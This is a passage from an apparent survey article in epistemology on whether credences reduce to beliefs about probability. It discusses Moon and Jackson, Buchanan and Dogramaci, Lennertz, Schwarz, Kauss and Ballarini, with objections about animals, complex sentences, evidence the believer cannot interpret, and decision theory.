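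A credence of 0.5 can't always be a belief that the objective chance is 0.5, either. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, gives the example of Amy, who has a credence of 0.5 that her package arrived earlier today. She knows that the chance is now 0 or 1, because the package either arrived or did not.

In *Credence*, Moon and Jackson (2020) agreed that these readings fail and instead proposed evidential probability, which is roughly the degree to which a person's evidence supports a proposition. In their example, Fred considers whether 567 × 123 = 69,741. He thinks it very unlikely before doing the multiplication and very likely afterwards. The equation is true in every possible world, so its objective probability was 1 all along, but Fred's first opinion was still sensible given what he knew.

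For Moon and Jackson, the belief need not contain a number. Someone who believes that it will probably rain has a high credence with no exact value, and someone who believes that it might rain has some credence above 0. Buchanan and Dogramaci think this explains why people can rarely tell by introspection whether their credence in rain is 0.86 or 0.87. Often the credence has no exact value, just as a character whom a novelist describes only as tall has no exact height.

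The most interesting argument for the view is that it explains probabilism, the claim that credences should obey the probability axioms. Suppose a man believes that rain is 80% probable and that rain or snow is 60% probable. These beliefs cannot both be true, so he is irrational for the same reason as anyone with contradictory beliefs. Buchanan and Dogramaci point out that this explanation needs no Dutch book arguments or measures of accuracy. On the usual view, the man is more confident of "rain" than of "rain or snow". Those two propositions are consistent, so his irrationality needs another explanation.

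Lennertz is sympathetic but argues that the explanation works only if the ordinary notion of evidential support already obeys the probability axioms and people can know this without empirical evidence. Philosophers who reject additivity would then be confused about a concept they use every day, which is hard to believe. The belief-first view therefore still needs arguments like Ramsey's and Joyce's, unless someone can show by other means that evidential support has this structure.

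### Who can form these beliefs

Keith Frankish objected in 2009 that children and animals can be more or less confident of things even though they lack the concept of probability. Moon and Jackson reply that the concepts involved can be very simple, and that a young child can think that Sally is probably at the mall and might be at home. They also borrow an example from Seth Yalcin, who says of his dog, "Fido thinks I might give him a bone", a remark few people would find odd.

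Bees are a harder case because they seem to have degrees of confidence but surely have no beliefs about probability. If bees always try a patch of flowers that has nectar nine times out of ten before one that has it five times out of ten, they seem more confident of finding nectar in the first patch. Moon and Jackson answer that bees have no credences, and that the bees' behaviour comes from mechanisms in their nervous systems, like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The two suggest that wherever we are inclined to attribute real confidence to a creature, we will also be inclined to attribute simple concepts of probability to it.

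This answer avoids clear counterexamples, but it may be too easy. If a dog's tendency to beg from the more generous of two people is enough to show that it has the concept "more likely", then having the concept requires little more than having the credence. If the concept requires more than such behavior, some dogs and infants probably have the credence without the concept.

Moon accepted the belief-first view, but his co-author was a dualist, and she soon published an argument against it. Jackson (2021), in *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs*, starts from sentences that a person can only just understand. Two of Sally's friends, Billy and Erica, have quarrelled. Sally tells her mother that, according to Billy, Erica claims to know that he thinks she is angry with him. Suppose that this is as much as her mother can take in. Knowing that Sally tends to take sides, she is only moderately confident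 that it is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Her mother can grasp the proposition, but nothing more complex.
2. She can have a credence in it.
3. The proposition that it is probable is more complex.
4. Nobody can believe a proposition that she cannot grasp.
5. So she has the credence without the belief about probability.

The argument applies to any view that treats a credence as a belief with extra content, whatever that content is. It works if even one person could have such a limit.

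One might object that if adding "probably" can make a proposition too hard to grasp, so can adding "not". If disbelieving a proposition is believing its negation, people could then believe some propositions that they could not disbelieve. Jackson prefers to reply that disbelief is a separate attitude, but also suggests that "not" may add less complexity than "probably", since two negations cancel out. The second reply is doubtful. Jackson concedes that Sally's mother could perhaps understand a negated sentence, and if she can understand "that's not true", she may also be able to understand "that's probably true". An exact probability such as 0.7 would be harder to add, but someone struggling to follow a sentence is unlikely to have an exact credence in it.

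Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that we would normally report her mother's opinion by saying that she thinks the story is quite likely to be true. They think that insisting she could have the credence without this thought assumes that the belief-first view is false. But Jackson supports the claim by arguing that the thought is more complex than the credence. This argument is strongest against Moon and Jackson's version, because that version adds a concept to the content of every credence. It doesn't apply to Easwaran's reduction, which relies on the whole pattern of a person's beliefs.

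### Evidence that a person cannot interpret

Lennertz defends the view against another objection, which Jason Konek raised in 2016 using the example of Amy's package. In Lennertz's version, Amy knows that the package has arrived if and only if the last digit of 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. She knows that this number is prime, so its last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9. She hasn't worked out which, so her credence that the package has arrived is 0.5. But she knows that her evidence settles the question, because the digit follows from arithmetic she understands. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in turn, so this one ends in 2 and the prime ends in 1, which means the package has arrived.) She therefore believes that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, and doesn't believe that it is 0.5.

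Moon and Jackson had answered a similar case by appealing to the person's total evidence. Amy's evidence includes the fact that she has not done the sum, and on all of this evidence the probability is 0.5. But the probability axioms assign probability 1 to every mathematical truth. If the evidential probability of a truth about the last digit of a number can be 0.5, evidential probability does not obey the axioms, and the explanation of probabilism fails. Fred's opinion of his multiplication raises the same problem. A defender could weaken the axioms to require certainty only about what the thinker can see must be true, much as Pettigrew did for the betting argument, but she would then be explaining a weaker norm than the usual one.

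Lennertz argues that Amy accepts that the probability is 0.5 without believing it, where accepting is meant in Bratman's sense of using something as a premise for present purposes. He compares her to Zelda, who is working out a tip to split among five people. Zelda's calculations alternate between $45 and $55, and her parking meter is running out, so she settles on $50 and asks everyone for $10. She knows that $50 is not the right answer by her own standards, but it is a sensible figure to use. Likewise, accepting a probability of 0.5 lets Amy decide whether to take a bet on the package or ask a neighbour to look for it.

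Lennertz develops this answer in two ways. On the first, credences include acceptances as well as beliefs, which is a problem because inconsistent acceptances are not always irrational. If Amy accepted both that the probability is 45% and that it is 55%, the two might support the same decision about whether to call her neighbour, though not about a bet at even odds. On the second, only beliefs count as credences, so Amy has no credence of 0.5 and merely acts as if she had one. Lennertz leans towards the second version because it keeps the explanation of probabilism.

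This is a large concession, however. People are often unsure about matters they know their evidence settles, such as the answer to a sum or the solution to a chess problem, and on this version they would have no middling credences about them. People can also usually decide what to accept, but Amy doesn't seem to have decided to be unsure.

### Whose evidence counts

On Moon and Jackson's version, a person's credence is a belief about what is probable on their own evidence. This implies that some apparent disagreements are not disagreements. Suppose the visitor gives 0.6 to Alice's owning the Ford, and a colleague who has learned that it isn't Bob's gives 0.86. Each could be right about what their own evidence supports, just as two people in different cities can both be right about the local weather, yet they seem to disagree about whether Alice owns the car.

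Buchanan and Dogramaci therefore drop any reference to the believer's evidence and hold that the visitor believes simply that the probability is 0.6. Whether this belief is true depends on the evidence of whoever is assessing it, an idea they adapt from John MacFarlane's work on words like "might". The colleague should count the visitor's belief as false, because the probability on his evidence is 0.86. When the visitor also learns that the car is not Bob's, she should agree that her earlier belief was false, although it was reasonable when she held it. The visitor's and the colleague's beliefs conflict because no assessor can count both as true. This requires that no body of evidence give a proposition more than one probability.

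The belief also requires less of the believer, because she need not think about evidence at all. A child can believe that it is noon without having heard of time zones, although whether the belief is true depends on the time zone. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept that anyone with a credence must have the concept of chance or likelihood, and think a theory of credence should not require much more.

Buchanan and Dogramaci also give an account of conditional credence. The visitor's credence that the car is Bob's, given that it is not Alice's, is 0.75. David Lewis proved in 1976 that conditional credence cannot in general be credence in a conditional proposition. They instead say that she believes, on the supposition that the car is not Alice's, that there is a 0.75 probability that it is Bob's. Conditionalization then becomes an ordinary inference. If the car is not Alice's, the probability that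 it is Bob's is 0.75, and it is not Alice's, so the probability that it is Bob's is 0.75.

However, Buchanan and Dogramaci's view requires giving up some other ordinary inferences. Suppose Arshile has two children, at least one of them a girl. The probability that both are girls is 1/3. If the older is a girl, the probability that both are is 1/2, and if the younger is a girl, it is again 1/2. Since the older or the younger must be a girl, reasoning by cases gives 1/2, which is wrong. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that English sentences combining "if" with "probably" already behave like this, and that everyone has to explain why. This seems fair, but it means that these beliefs do not follow the ordinary logic of outright belief.

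### Schwarz's criticisms

Schwarz objected in 2026 that a person's credence in a proposition can differ from her judgement of how probable her evidence makes it. A woman might accept bets on a proposition and say that she is confident of it, but also judge that her evidence gives it a low probability. Perhaps she is irrational, but we can make sense of her. Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and Jeffrey didn't think that credences had to match evidential support. Rudolf Carnap thought they should, but only as a norm. If having a high credence were simply believing that one's evidence makes the proposition probable, nobody could break that norm as she does.

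This is a strong objection to Moon and Jackson. Buchanan and Dogramaci anticipated it and replied that "the probability is high" and "the probability is high on my evidence" are different beliefs with different roles. Only the first leads directly to action, so the woman can hold the first and reject the second. But by their own rule, she should assess a claim about probability by her total evidence. Since she thinks her evidence gives the proposition a low probability, she should count her belief that the probability is high as false. Someone who is more confident than her evidence warrants is much easier to imagine than someone who holds a belief she regards as false.

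Schwarz suggests a repair, on which a claim about probability could be true or false relative to a probability measure instead of a body of evidence. The woman's belief is then true relative to the measure that represents her opinions, whatever her evidence supports. This answers the objection and leaves the link between credence and evidence as a norm, but it again raises a worry about circularity like Christensen's. Unlike an ordinary belief, this kind of belief does not represent the world as being a certain way, and Schwarz suspects that we can understand it only by using the concept of credence.

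Moon and Jackson's defence similarly depends on an assumption about language, that "it will probably rain" states a proposition. Some philosophers of language hold instead that a speaker uses it to express confidence that it will rain. If that is right, "she believes that it will probably rain" may be just another way of reporting her credence, and the equivalence Moon and Jackson defend does not support the reduction.

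Schwarz also objects on the basis of decision theory, which uses only credences and utilities. If credences are beliefs about probability, then only those beliefs guide action. Sydney goes to the kitchen because she believes that there is probably beer in the fridge, and her plain belief that there is beer in the fridge has no effect on what she does. If we give her plain belief a role as well, we have to change decision theory, and beliefs about probability no longer have the role that credences have in the standard version.

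Moon and Jackson can accept the change. They suggest that people rely on plain beliefs when little is at stake and on beliefs about probability when more is, as many dualists say of belief and credence. The complaint is then no worse for them than Jeffrey's challenge is for dualists. It is a bigger problem for Buchanan and Dogramaci, because they start from the claim that Bayesian decision theory is so successful that it must correctly describe some state of mind.

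Schwarz also argues that what a credence measures cannot itself be a belief about a number, because the scale from 0 to 1 is only a convention. Defenders can meet this objection because both versions allow beliefs that one thing is more likely than another. Numbers could represent a person's system of such beliefs, just as they represent comparative confidence on the comparativists' view.

### Tendencies and feelings

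In *Credence as doxastic tendency* (2018), Dominik Kauss reduces credence to belief without adding anything to the content of the belief. He proposes that a person's credence in a proposition is her tendency towards believing it, with outright belief at the top of the scale. Kauss distinguishes this tendency from resilience, which is how firmly she holds her position. Two people could both believe something outright, with credence 1, while one would give it up far more readily. Differences in resilience explain how a person can be surer of some beliefs than of others, the point Roorda had pressed against the certainty view. Jackson names Kauss's account as a possible exception to the argument about hard sentences, since the credence and the belief have the same content.

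Lotteries are difficult for Kauss's view that credence is a tendency to believe outright. Someone who holds one ticket in a million may have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose and yet refuse, on principle, to believe outright that it will. She has no tendency to believe this in the ordinary sense, so Kauss needs another sense in which her tendency is nearly as strong as it could be.

*Doxastic Gradualism Without Credences* (2025) dispenses with credences and treats confidence as a feeling, varying in degree, that people have about their own thinking. This feeling, together with beliefs about probabilities, is meant to explain everything that seems to call for credences. Ballarini also uses beliefs about probabilities to explain deliberate reasoning. Because confidence is not itself a belief about probability, a person could feel sure of something that she judges improbable, as in Schwarz's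 example. The account faces Ramsey's old objection that "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". Someone who is certain of her own name usually feels nothing about it. Saying that the feeling arises only when a question comes up would not explain how she was already certain of her name before anybody asked.
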